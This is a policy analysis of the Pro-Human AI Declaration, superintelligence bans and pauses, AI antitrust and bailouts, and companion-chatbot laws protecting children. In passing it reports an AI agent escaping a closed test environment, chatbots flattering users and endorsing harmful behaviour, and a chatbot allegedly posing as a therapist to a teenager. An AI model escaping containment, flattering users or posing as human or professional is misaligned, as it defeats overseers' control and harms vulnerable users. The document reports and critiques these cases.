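The bill has the toughest enforcement. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means dissolution, though Sanders and Casar's summary doesn't explain it. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence. Penalties this severe require a precise definition of superintelligence, which the bill lacks. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes the reaction to AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem mathematicians had been stuck on since 1859. A regulator could plausibly argue that existing models already match people across a broad range of tasks, and order a company to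 destroy products that millions of people use. The same models would fall well short of FLI's 2025 description of superintelligence, so someone could support the Declaration's ban and oppose the bill's.

The bill's pause is easier to lift than the Declaration's ban. It ends when a regulator has working rules, whether or not scientists agree that superintelligence is safe. Companies could then resume building advanced AI as long as they passed the reviews and stayed below the permanent ban's threshold.

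Amodei's waiting period limits the speed of AI improvement but mostly doesn't address autonomy. During the wait, a company couldn't use its new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. If the wait lasts W days, the company can complete at most 365/W rounds of improvement a year, even if training takes no time. A 90-day wait would allow four rounds and a 60-day wait six. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would allow 26. Since training a leading model takes much longer than two weeks, this version probably won't slow progress much until AI has made training far faster. The company can also keep using its older models for research during the wait, and Parekh notes that it can use the new one for safety and security work.

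Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, made a similar calculation. He assumed, generously in his view, that Anthropic would develop six more generations of models between the start of recursive self-improvement and a loss of control. Six 14-day waits would then give humanity 84 more days. Häggström compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the sensible thing is to stop the car. His calculation leaves out the possibility that a company finds a serious problem during one of the waits and stops. Amodei calls the 14 days a "first small step" and says that Anthropic may lengthen them.

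Of the companies' proposals, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* is closest to the Declaration in its aims, but it is also the vaguest. Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do, which resembles "Meaningful Human Control". But they don't set the threshold, or specify who would check that companies respect it and what the penalty would be for those that don't.

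They do suggest a measurement. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity as a shared yardstick, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to each of the $N$ words that actually came next, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

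A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four words each time, and a better model has a lower score. (In practice models predict fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) Regulators can compare scores between models, at least if everyone uses the same text and splits it up the same way. But perplexity doesn't measure ability relative to people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit, and nobody knows which score corresponds to being able to out-plan a government.

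The limits would also change. In a statement that Landymore quotes, Altman wrote that they "can increase over time as confidence in safety measures increases". Downes (2026) calls this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal. That's a little harsh, because a company that couldn't show adequate safeguards would have to stop. But Downes is mostly right as long as the company itself decides what is adequate.

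The Declaration also doesn't name an enforcer, so it's no more ready to become law than OpenAI's proposal. Unlike the other plans, the Declaration gives the public a formal role. Altman and Brockman agree that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they don't make public approval a condition for passing a threshold. Under the bill, elected politicians decide once, when they vote for it. Amodei would leave most later decisions to an agency and its testers.

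### The main objections

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because the benefits would be lost. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, began his career as a biologist and went into AI because he thought it would eventually do more than anything else to speed up the search for treatments. OpenAI likewise considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". FLI's reply is in the Declaration's preamble, which promises "unprecedented health and prosperity" from AI tools that people can control. The ban wouldn't affect a specialised system that designs drugs, so little would be lost if such systems can cure most diseases. But if only a superintelligence could cure Alzheimer's, every year of the ban would mean more deaths, and FLI would have to argue that the risk of losing control is worse, which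 it doesn't do in the Declaration.

Amodei also believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So he accepts, as the signers do, that safety is a condition for going ahead. But he would let his company continue until it became convinced of the danger, whereas the signers would make everyone wait until scientists and the public were convinced of the safety.

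His other reason is China. "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," he writes. This is a stronger objection to a long restriction than to a short one. In Parekh's account, Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Chinese developers carried on at the same pace, a six-month lead would be enough to cover two 90-day waits, but not a ban that lasts until scientists agree, which could take decades.

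FLI doesn't answer this objection directly in the Declaration. The preamble comes closest, claiming that the race to replace endangers national security, which suggests that an uncontrollable superintelligence would also threaten the country that built it. If that's right, winning the race is worth nothing. But the argument protects Americans only if China's government also accepts it, and none of the 33 principles mentions a treaty. The Sanders and Casar bill is better on this, since it would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence anywhere. Amodei also wants talks with China and strict export controls. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He considers a wait of a few months reasonable,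 but not an open-ended ban.

Vagueness is a less dramatic objection but probably a more damaging one in a legislature. In the passage Häggström quotes, Amodei complains that people often treat recursive self-improvement as all or nothing, when it is "a broad spectrum of activities" ranging from code that filters data to AI that builds its own successors. He wasn't writing about the Declaration, but the complaint applies to it. FLI's best defence is that it asked the signers to agree only with the spirit of the principles, leaving the definitions to lawmakers, as statements of this kind normally do. But lawmakers may choose definitions the signers never had in mind, as the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill suggests.

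It is also unclear who would obey a ban. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would support a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). Scientific American's article on that offer includes the objection that, even leaving China aside, "Elon Musk would never slow down." Musk's record since he signed the 2023 pause letter gives this some support. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that he responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, but welcoming an essay doesn't commit him to slowing down.

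The signers want to take the decision away from the companies. Under "Independent Oversight", reviewers could forbid Musk to build the system whether or not he wanted to slow down. Karpf, who doubts that the industry should police itself, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to pace it. Häggström, by contrast, objects to Anthropic's conditions because he thinks a company "on track to destroy the world" should take any chance to delay, whatever its rivals do.

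There is some evidence that companies will stop on their own. In early September Sanders's office accused OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic of doing nothing meaningful about their old promises to halt development if their safeguards fell behind. Since then OpenAI has said it paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and says it used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues. In both cases, though, the company itself decided when to stop and when it was safe to go on.

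A law would remove that discretion only if regulators could detect violations, and the Declaration contains nothing about inspecting data centres or tracking AI chips. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), a draft bill from three weeks after the launch, would take the cruder approach of stopping the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Inspectors can detect construction much more easily than a training run, but a company could still train a more powerful model in its existing data centres.

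## Monopolies, bailouts and democratic consent

A ban on superintelligence would leave most of the AI industry in business. The second theme, Avoiding Concentration of Power, is about who owns that industry, who profits from it and who decides how much it changes other people's lives. Some of the theme's six principles are much closer to being law than others.

Under "No AI Monopolies", *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for avoiding AI monopolies that "concentrate power, stifle innovation, and imperil entrepreneurship". US antitrust law doesn't forbid a company to be a monopoly, only to become or remain one by improper means. A laboratory that won the whole market because its model was the best would have broken no law. The signers would presumably still object to its monopoly, so they would need a new law to prevent it. Under "No Corporate Welfare", AI companies would get no government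 bailouts and no exemptions from regulatory oversight.

"Shared Prosperity" and "Genuine Value Creation" are goals. The signers want the benefits of AI "shared broadly" but don't choose a tax, a wage rule or any other method. They also want developers to concentrate on "solving real problems and creating authentic value". No court could enforce this, because judges would have to decide whether products such as entertainment video generators have authentic value.

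The last two principles are about who decides. "Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions" requires "democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree" for decisions about AI's role in transforming work and society, so the requirement applies to presidents as well as chief executives. But some transitions happen without anyone deciding on them. If 10,000 firms each replace two bookkeepers with AI, the occupation may disappear, and it's unclear what the public would vote on.

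"Avoid Societal Lock-In" concerns situations that later generations can't change. A government that used AI to watch all its citizens and break up any opposition before it could organise might stay in power forever. An unpopular tax isn't lock-in, because the next legislature can repeal it. The two principles can conflict, since a majority could vote to hand power permanently to an AI system, which the signers would apparently still forbid.

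### OpenAI and the federal backstop

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested in an interview that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let companies finance chips for data centres. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied "Exactly", according to a letter from the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) to Sam Altman.

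A loan guarantee is a promise to repay the lenders if the borrower can't. AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) quotes Friar as saying that a guarantee would "really drop the cost of the financing". Suppose lenders want 9% interest on $100 billion for chips that may be obsolete in a few years, but would accept 5% with a guarantee. The guarantee would save the borrower $4 billion a year. Taxpayers could lose up to $100 billion if the borrower fails, and would get nothing if it succeeds unless the government charges a fee.

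Friar withdrew the remark that night. "I used the word 'backstop' and it muddied the point," she wrote, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI did "not have or want government guarantees" for its data centres. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, ruled out a bailout because the country had at least five major frontier model developers. "If one fails, others will take its place," he said in a statement quoted by Quartz. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported that other officials said the idea was not under consideration.

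Sacks's reasoning connects the bailout and monopoly principles, because a government can more easily let a company fail if it has rivals. But rivals may not be enough to prevent a bailout. In a November 2025 letter covered by FedScoop, Warren suggested that OpenAI might be trying to "entangle itself with the federal government and the broader economy" until the government had to rescue it. She pointed out in her January letter that OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and that its partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it. Another laboratory could replace ChatGPT fairly quickly, but it couldn't repay those lenders. Warren's claim about OpenAI's motives is harder to support, since a company that expected huge demand might sign the same contracts.

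Her estimate of OpenAI's finances is also rough. She assumed revenue of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years, a total of $1.1 trillion, which leaves a gap of $300 billion. Adding the $90 billion that the company expected in 2026 and 2027 would reduce the gap to $210 billion. But she compared the commitments with revenue without first subtracting staff and other costs, so the real gap could be much larger.

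Warren was right that the retraction was narrow. Altman refused guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres, but he didn't reject support for the industry as a whole. Nine days before Friar's interview, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit, originally meant for chip factories, to AI servers and data centres. It had also recommended grants, loans and loan guarantees to expand American manufacturing, including production of parts for the power grid.

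The signers don't define a bailout, so it's hard to tell how much government support for AI companies they oppose. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists several kinds that the government already gives, including tax credits for data centres and backing for a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which would power Microsoft's data centres. A 35% credit on a $10 billion data centre is worth $3.5 billion whether or not the company is in financial trouble. The principle's title refers to corporate welfare, which ordinarily includes such a credit, but its text mentions only bailouts and exemptions from oversight. A law against bailouts would need to cover at least guarantees, because by the time a guaranteed company fails, the government has already promised to pay.

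Opponents of a bailout have continued to prepare for the possibility of one. In June 2026, Warren and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to collect data on how exposed financial companies are to AI, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Ahead of Committee Hearing on AI and the American Dream* (2026). Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, urges policymakers to prepare to refuse a bailout.

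Meanwhile, the White House became interested in owning part of the industry. Donald Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, days after Bernie Sanders had made a similar case (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). By July, Altman was reportedly floating the idea that leading AI companies should each give 5% of their equity to a US sovereign fund (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, 2026). He argued that a public stake is the best way to share the benefits of AI (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Floats Giving Government 5% Share in Company*, 2026). That autumn, Trump ruled out nationalising the laboratories but said of taking shares, "Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) adds that Anthropic and the administration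 denied having discussed a stake in that company.

Public ownership of shares in AI companies would be one way to achieve "Shared Prosperity", but it is hard to reconcile with "No Corporate Welfare". A government that owns 5% of OpenAI loses money when a regulator delays a product, and has another reason to rescue the company if it runs out of cash. If the president arranged the purchase privately with a chief executive, it would also closely resemble the "unilateral corporate or government decree" that the signers reject.

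### Competition in late 2026

Nobody has a monopoly on AI models. In August, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce federal antitrust law, called competition among developers of language models "pretty ferocious" (Casper, 2026, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*). He pointed to the almost weekly releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. This is good evidence that those four compete, but weak evidence that another company could join them, because a newcomer would have to pay for enormous quantities of chips and electricity. Ferguson was more worried about those inputs. He thought that monopolies in chips, energy or construction could squeeze the developers, or that a company could buy control of something they all need.

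Antitrust officials have mostly investigated deals in which a large company hires a start-up's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the company. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, made such a deal with the chip start-up Groq in December 2025. The Justice Department has formally asked Nvidia for information, and PYMNTS reports that the department is examining whether the companies chose that structure to avoid an antitrust review. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) argued in a letter to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that such deals consolidate the industry and could raise prices. The FTC announced its own inquiry in January.

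These deals are difficult to undo because a court can cancel a licence but can hardly order engineers back to their former employer. Ferguson told an audience in June that some companies believe they "don't have to file with us at all", and that completed transactions are hard to unwind, according to MLex (2026). Microsoft's $650 million deal with the start-up Inflection was an early example, and the FTC opened an investigation into it, according to ABA Journal's *Regulators set the stage for AI antitrust battles*. Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, moved to Microsoft with many of his staff and has since signed the Declaration, which includes a line against monopolies.

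Ferguson is unenthusiastic about regulating AI. White & Case's *Eyes on AI* quotes him as saying that the country should give the industry "the space to realize its full potential". But in *Prepared Remarks of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026), he says conservatives should oppose "concentrated market power", though not "bigness" as such. His wording is close to that of "No AI Monopolies", and his position helps explain how conservatives could endorse the same line as Ralph Nader.

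### Acemoglu and Autor on sharing prosperity

Breaking up a monopoly may lower prices, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a job. Two signers, the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, have a more specific account of how workers could gain from AI. In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?*, a 2023 policy memo with their colleague Simon Johnson, they argued that companies and governments can choose what kind of AI to build, and that the industry was putting too much effort into replacing people.

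The reasoning comes from models that treat production as a set of tasks, which Acemoglu developed with the economist Pascual Restrepo. If an economy spends equal amounts on each of 100 tasks and people do 60 of them, workers receive 60% of all income. If machines take over ten of those tasks, the workers' share falls to 50%, and output has to grow by a fifth to keep total wages the same. Technology can also create new tasks for people, or make people better at the ones they have. If 20 new tasks appeared and people did them all, they would do 70 of 120, and their share would recover to about 58%.

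Autor thinks AI could help people without elite training do more expert work. His example is the nurse practitioner, a nurse with extra training who diagnoses patients and prescribes drugs, which only doctors used to do. With good AI support, more people might move into work like this. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found some evidence for this in customer support, where agents with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour, and the newest and least skilled agents resolved 34% more.

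To encourage this, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson proposed taxing employment and equipment more equally, because an employer pays payroll tax on a bookkeeper's wages but not on bookkeeping software. They also wanted public money for research on AI that complements workers, limits on workplace surveillance, and a centre of AI expertise inside the government. The unions at the launch preferred to give workers a direct say through collective bargaining.

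The same product can help workers at first and replace them later. An assistant that learns from the best support agents makes beginners better, and a few years later it may answer customers itself. Officials awarding research money would have to predict whether a product will go on to replace workers. Autor's route may also mainly shift income between workers, since doctors could lose some of what nurses gain, while the AI's owners do well either way. Still, unlike the phrase "shared broadly", it gives legislators something specific to act on.

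### Do strict safety rules protect the largest companies?

The signers want more rules and less concentration, but rules can increase concentration. Suppose safety testing costs $50 million per model. That is 0.25% of the $20 billion annual revenue rate OpenAI reached in 2025, but half the annual revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. The start-up might give up or sell itself to OpenAI. A licensing system could have the same effect, especially if the big companies helped to write it.

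Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting models trained with little computing power, or by charging fees in proportion to revenue. Neither works perfectly. The signers want testing for chatbots in general, and a small company's chatbot can harm a teenager as easily as a large one's. The ban on superintelligence, by contrast, would at first restrict only the leading companies. It might even make the market more competitive, because rivals could use the time to catch up.

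The suspicion that AI companies use safety as a cover for market power became a practical matter in September 2026. In his essay calling for a slowdown, Dario Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between laboratories, since rivals who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. Within a week, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this made subscriptions less valuable.

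The lawyers built the complaint from the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). That evidence seems thin, because chief executives can praise the same essay on the same day without agreeing to do anything. But the plaintiffs' broader argument is reasonable. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and object only to what the complaint calls "collective restraint" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

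The request for a waiver drew criticism. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported Ferguson's view that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and antitrust exemptions at the same time. The administration later criticized the request too, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it "a ruse" and proposed another structure for safety talks. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks the laboratories already have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests. If he's right, much of that cooperation wouldn't need a waiver.

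Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The attempt is a useful test of "Democratic Authority" because a vote in Congress is democratic, but few voters would expect to find the rules for AI competition in a law about the military.

"No Corporate Welfare" seems to rule out the waiver, since antitrust enforcement is a form of oversight. The signers don't need one, because companies that stop when a statute requires it haven't made an agreement with each other. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. Although he is suing to stop a slowdown, he and the signers agree that the companies shouldn't arrange one themselves.

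Competition can also make AI more dangerous. Suppose each of $n$ companies has a probability $p$ of skipping an essential safety test in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that at least one skips it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 10%, the result is 19% for two companies, 41% for five and 65% for ten. Competition may also raise $p$ itself, because a careful company loses customers to a careless one. In July, staff at several leading laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

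Supporters of breaking up the big companies could reply that splitting a laboratory in two would leave each half with half the chips, and both might progress more slowly. The chip market is a harder case for the signers, because a monopolist usually sells less at a higher price. Nvidia's dominance may therefore be slowing the race, and a successful antitrust case against it could speed the race up. A single safe monopoly would hardly satisfy the signers either. If it made a mistake, there would be no rival to switch to, and its owners could gain the lasting power that "Avoid Societal Lock-In" is meant to prevent.

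Most of this conflict depends on safety being voluntary. If a law forces every company to run the same tests and stop at the same limit, caution no longer puts a company at a disadvantage, and having more competitors is less dangerous. Some danger remains because regulators have to inspect every company, and an agency that can monitor five laboratories may not be able to monitor fifty. The signers haven't decided how many laboratories they want.

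## Children, companion chatbots and labels on AI content

The third theme, Protecting the Human Experience, covers AI's effects on its users, especially children. Much of it is aimed at companion chatbots, which act as a friend, partner or confidant. Competition may lower the price of a chatbot, but it won't prevent a company from building one that a lonely 13-year-old can't stop using. It may even encourage this, because companies also compete for users' time.

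The theme opens with "Defense of Family and Community Bonds", under which AI should not supplant family, friendship, faith communities or local ties. For example, a widower might talk to a chatbot every evening instead of phoning his daughter. It's hard to see what a court could do about this, though, since he chose the chatbot and may be happier for it.

"Child Protection" is easier to apply than "Right to Grow". *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for stopping companies from exploiting children through "emotional attachment or leverage". A chatbot uses leverage if it tells a girl that it will be hurt when she logs off. "Right to Grow" covers slower damage to children's physical, mental or social development. A boy whose chatbot writes all his essays may never learn to build an argument, but the harm would take years to show, and researchers would struggle to separate it from the effects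 of his phone and school.

"No Behavioral Addiction" protects adults too. It rules out compulsive use that comes from manipulation, attachment or "sycophantic validation" (flattery and automatic agreement). "No Deceptive Identity" requires a chatbot to identify itself as artificial, nonhuman and "not a professional", and bars it from claiming experiences it lacks. A bot that told a grieving user it had lost its mother too would break this rule. "Bot-or-Not Labeling" requires labels on any AI content that people could reasonably mistake for human work.

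The most demanding of the seven, "Pre-Deployment Safety Testing", would require companies to test chatbots "like drugs" for harms such as increasing suicidal thoughts, worsening mental illness and escalating a crisis.

### The case of Megan Garcia

Megan Garcia of Florida signed the Declaration after suing the chatbot company Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. For months he had been talking to chatbots on the company's service, where users converse with invented characters. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024, and that both founders had worked at Google before starting Character.AI and were later rehired there.

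Garcia alleged that a chatbot had drawn her son into sexualised conversations and prompted his death, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026) summarises the filings, in which her lawyers argued that the service had few if any ways to protect him or warn an adult and had misleadingly presented itself as a friend, a romantic partner and even a psychotherapist. In Senate testimony quoted by K-12 Dive, she accused the company of making its chatbots seem human so that children would trust them and stay "endlessly engaged".

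Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product where her claims concerned its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned ideas in the conversations, such as a character's opinions.

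The ruling helped other families who wanted to sue, but it doesn't show that Garcia's allegations were true. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume the allegations are true and ask whether the law would then offer a remedy. The evidence would have come out at trial, but there was no trial. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed all the defendants had agreed to settle, and that they also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). So no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning about speech.

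If Garcia's account is right, several of the declaration's principles would have applied. "Child Protection" covers the child's attachment to the chatbot, "No Behavioral Addiction" covers the endless engagement, and "No Deceptive Identity" covers the chatbot posing as a therapist. Testing before release might have shown how the characters responded to a child in crisis.

Labels would probably have done much less. Character.AI already displayed a reminder that everything its characters said was made up. People can become attached to something they know is artificial, as readers do to characters in novels, so a notice mostly helps users who were deceived. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

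### Testing chatbots "like drugs"

In a typical drug trial, researchers assign patients at random to the drug or to a placebo, follow both groups for a fixed period, and compare them on outcomes they chose in advance. Random assignment makes the groups alike in everything except the treatment. Without it, researchers who found more depression among heavy chatbot users couldn't tell whether chatbots caused the depression or depressed people sought out chatbots.

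The first difficulty with doing the same for chatbots is the control group. Participants can't be given a placebo because they know whether they are talking to a chatbot, and those who aren't allowed the new product can use a rival's. A more practical trial would compare two versions of the same chatbot, such as one that remembers earlier conversations and one that doesn't. This would show whether memory does harm, but not whether people would be better off without the chatbot.

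The outcomes the signers list also need different methods. A company can test in a few days whether a chatbot escalates a crisis by having people or other AI systems play distressed users and checking the replies. To measure an increase in suicidal thoughts, it needs to study many real users, because simulated users don't have suicidal thoughts.

Suppose, in an invented example, that 4% of teenagers have suicidal thoughts over some period and that a new chatbot raises this to 5%. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, the number of users needed in each group is roughly

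$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 and 0.84 reflect the usual standards, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a rise from 4% to 5% would take about 6,700 users in each group. If the chatbot doubled the rate to 8%, about 550 in each group would be enough. The smaller effect would still matter, because one percentage point among a million teenage users is 10,000 more teenagers with suicidal thoughts.

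Drug regulators faced this problem with antidepressants. In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pooled 24 trials with more than 4,400 children and teenagers, and found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of those who took the drugs, compared with 2% of those on a placebo. By the same formula, a single trial would have needed about 1,100 patients in each group to detect that difference reliably. The average trial had fewer than 200 patients in total. Companies had tested the drugs properly by the standards of the time, and the danger became clear only when the FDA pooled the results.

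A chatbot company would find it easier to enroll large numbers of people, because it may have millions of users and technology companies routinely give different users different versions of a product to see which they prefer. But a trial on 13,400 teenagers is already a small release, so "pre-deployment" would have to mean before general release. For ethical reasons, researchers would probably also have to exclude teenagers who were already suicidal, although the test is supposed to protect them.

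The length of the trial is the hardest part to settle. The antidepressant trials lasted between 4 and 16 weeks, while Setzer used Character.AI for most of a year. A drug also stays the same after approval, whereas a company may update its chatbot several times during a six-month trial. Testing each update for six months would stop most updates, including those that make a chatbot safer. Legislators could require long trials only for features likely to create attachment, such as memory or romantic role-play, and accept quick simulated tests for the rest.

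Drug makers also need a regulator's approval before they can sell a drug. The signers don't name a regulator for chatbots or say how much harm would keep one off the market. All drugs have side effects, and regulators weigh them against the benefits, which they couldn't do with a test for harms alone.

### Studies of chatbots and mental health

Researchers have run a few trials of this kind, with mixed results. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, assigned 981 adults to different kinds of ChatGPT conversation for four weeks. People who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Since the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, lonely people may have talked to it more.

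In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues studied 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. They gave some of them a chatbot that specialists had built for therapy and put the others on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by about half on average among the users, far more than in the waiting group. The comparison slightly overstates the chatbot's benefit, because people on a waiting list get no attention. Still, the result is a problem for a strict reading of "not a professional", since the chatbot helped by doing some of a therapist's work.

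The best evidence for the principle on addiction comes from a study of sycophancy by Stanford computer scientists. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that AI systems in the study endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. Even one conversation with a flattering AI made participants more certain that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to resolve it. They also trusted the flattering AI more and wanted to use it again, so a company that trains its model to please users has a reason to keep the flattery.

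These experiments involved adults, and the longest lasted weeks, so we can learn little from them about teenagers. The case for protecting children therefore depends mostly on individual tragedies, lawsuits and the reasonable assumption that children are more easily manipulated than adults. These may well be enough to justify precautions, but legislators can't determine from them which features do the damage.

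### Laws on companion chatbots

California has gone furthest towards turning this theme into law. Its first companion chatbot law, SB 243, passed in 2025 and still applied in December 2026. A company must tell users that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would be misled, and must have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and referring users to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also guard against sexually explicit images and remind the user every three hours to take a break.

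SB 243 directs companies to use "evidence-based methods" to detect suicidal thoughts, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that the bill doesn't define the phrase. One company could count any mention of wanting to die and another only an explicit plan, so their figures would not be comparable.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025, but on 10 September 2026 he signed a successor, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025 after what *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, calls "coaching by ChatGPT". The bill passed the state Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4.

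From 1 July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). It must describe how it tested for harm, explain why if it used only public benchmarks, and take steps to reduce the risks it finds. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child's chatbot won't remember past conversations or send notifications, and it will stop after an hour at a time or two hours a day. Companies must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from simulating romantic interest, flattering a child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

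The federal GUARD Act would go further and ban AI companions for minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. Senator Blumenthal's office explained that the bill would also make it a crime for companies to knowingly or recklessly offer minors chatbots that engage in sexually explicit conduct.

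| Principle | SB 243, in force | Adam's Law, main duties from July 2027 | GUARD Act, not yet law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child Protection | Limits on sexual content for known minors | No simulated romance or claims of a special relationship with a child | No AI companions for minors |
| No Behavioral Addiction | Break reminders for known minors | Default time limits, no notifications, no excessive flattery | Only the ban for minors |
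| No Deceptive Identity | Notice if a reasonable person would be misled | No claims to a child of being human or conscious | Disclosure to all ages, including the lack of professional credentials |
| Pre-Deployment Safety Testing | None | The company's own risk assessment | None |

Adam's Law is the closest match to the Declaration, but it falls well short of testing chatbots "like drugs". It doesn't require trials on people, and companies can release chatbots without approval. Independent auditors will check compliance, but the first audits of chatbots already on the market aren't due until 2029, and companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption may cover some of the riskiest products, such as those of Character.AI, which is small compared with Google.

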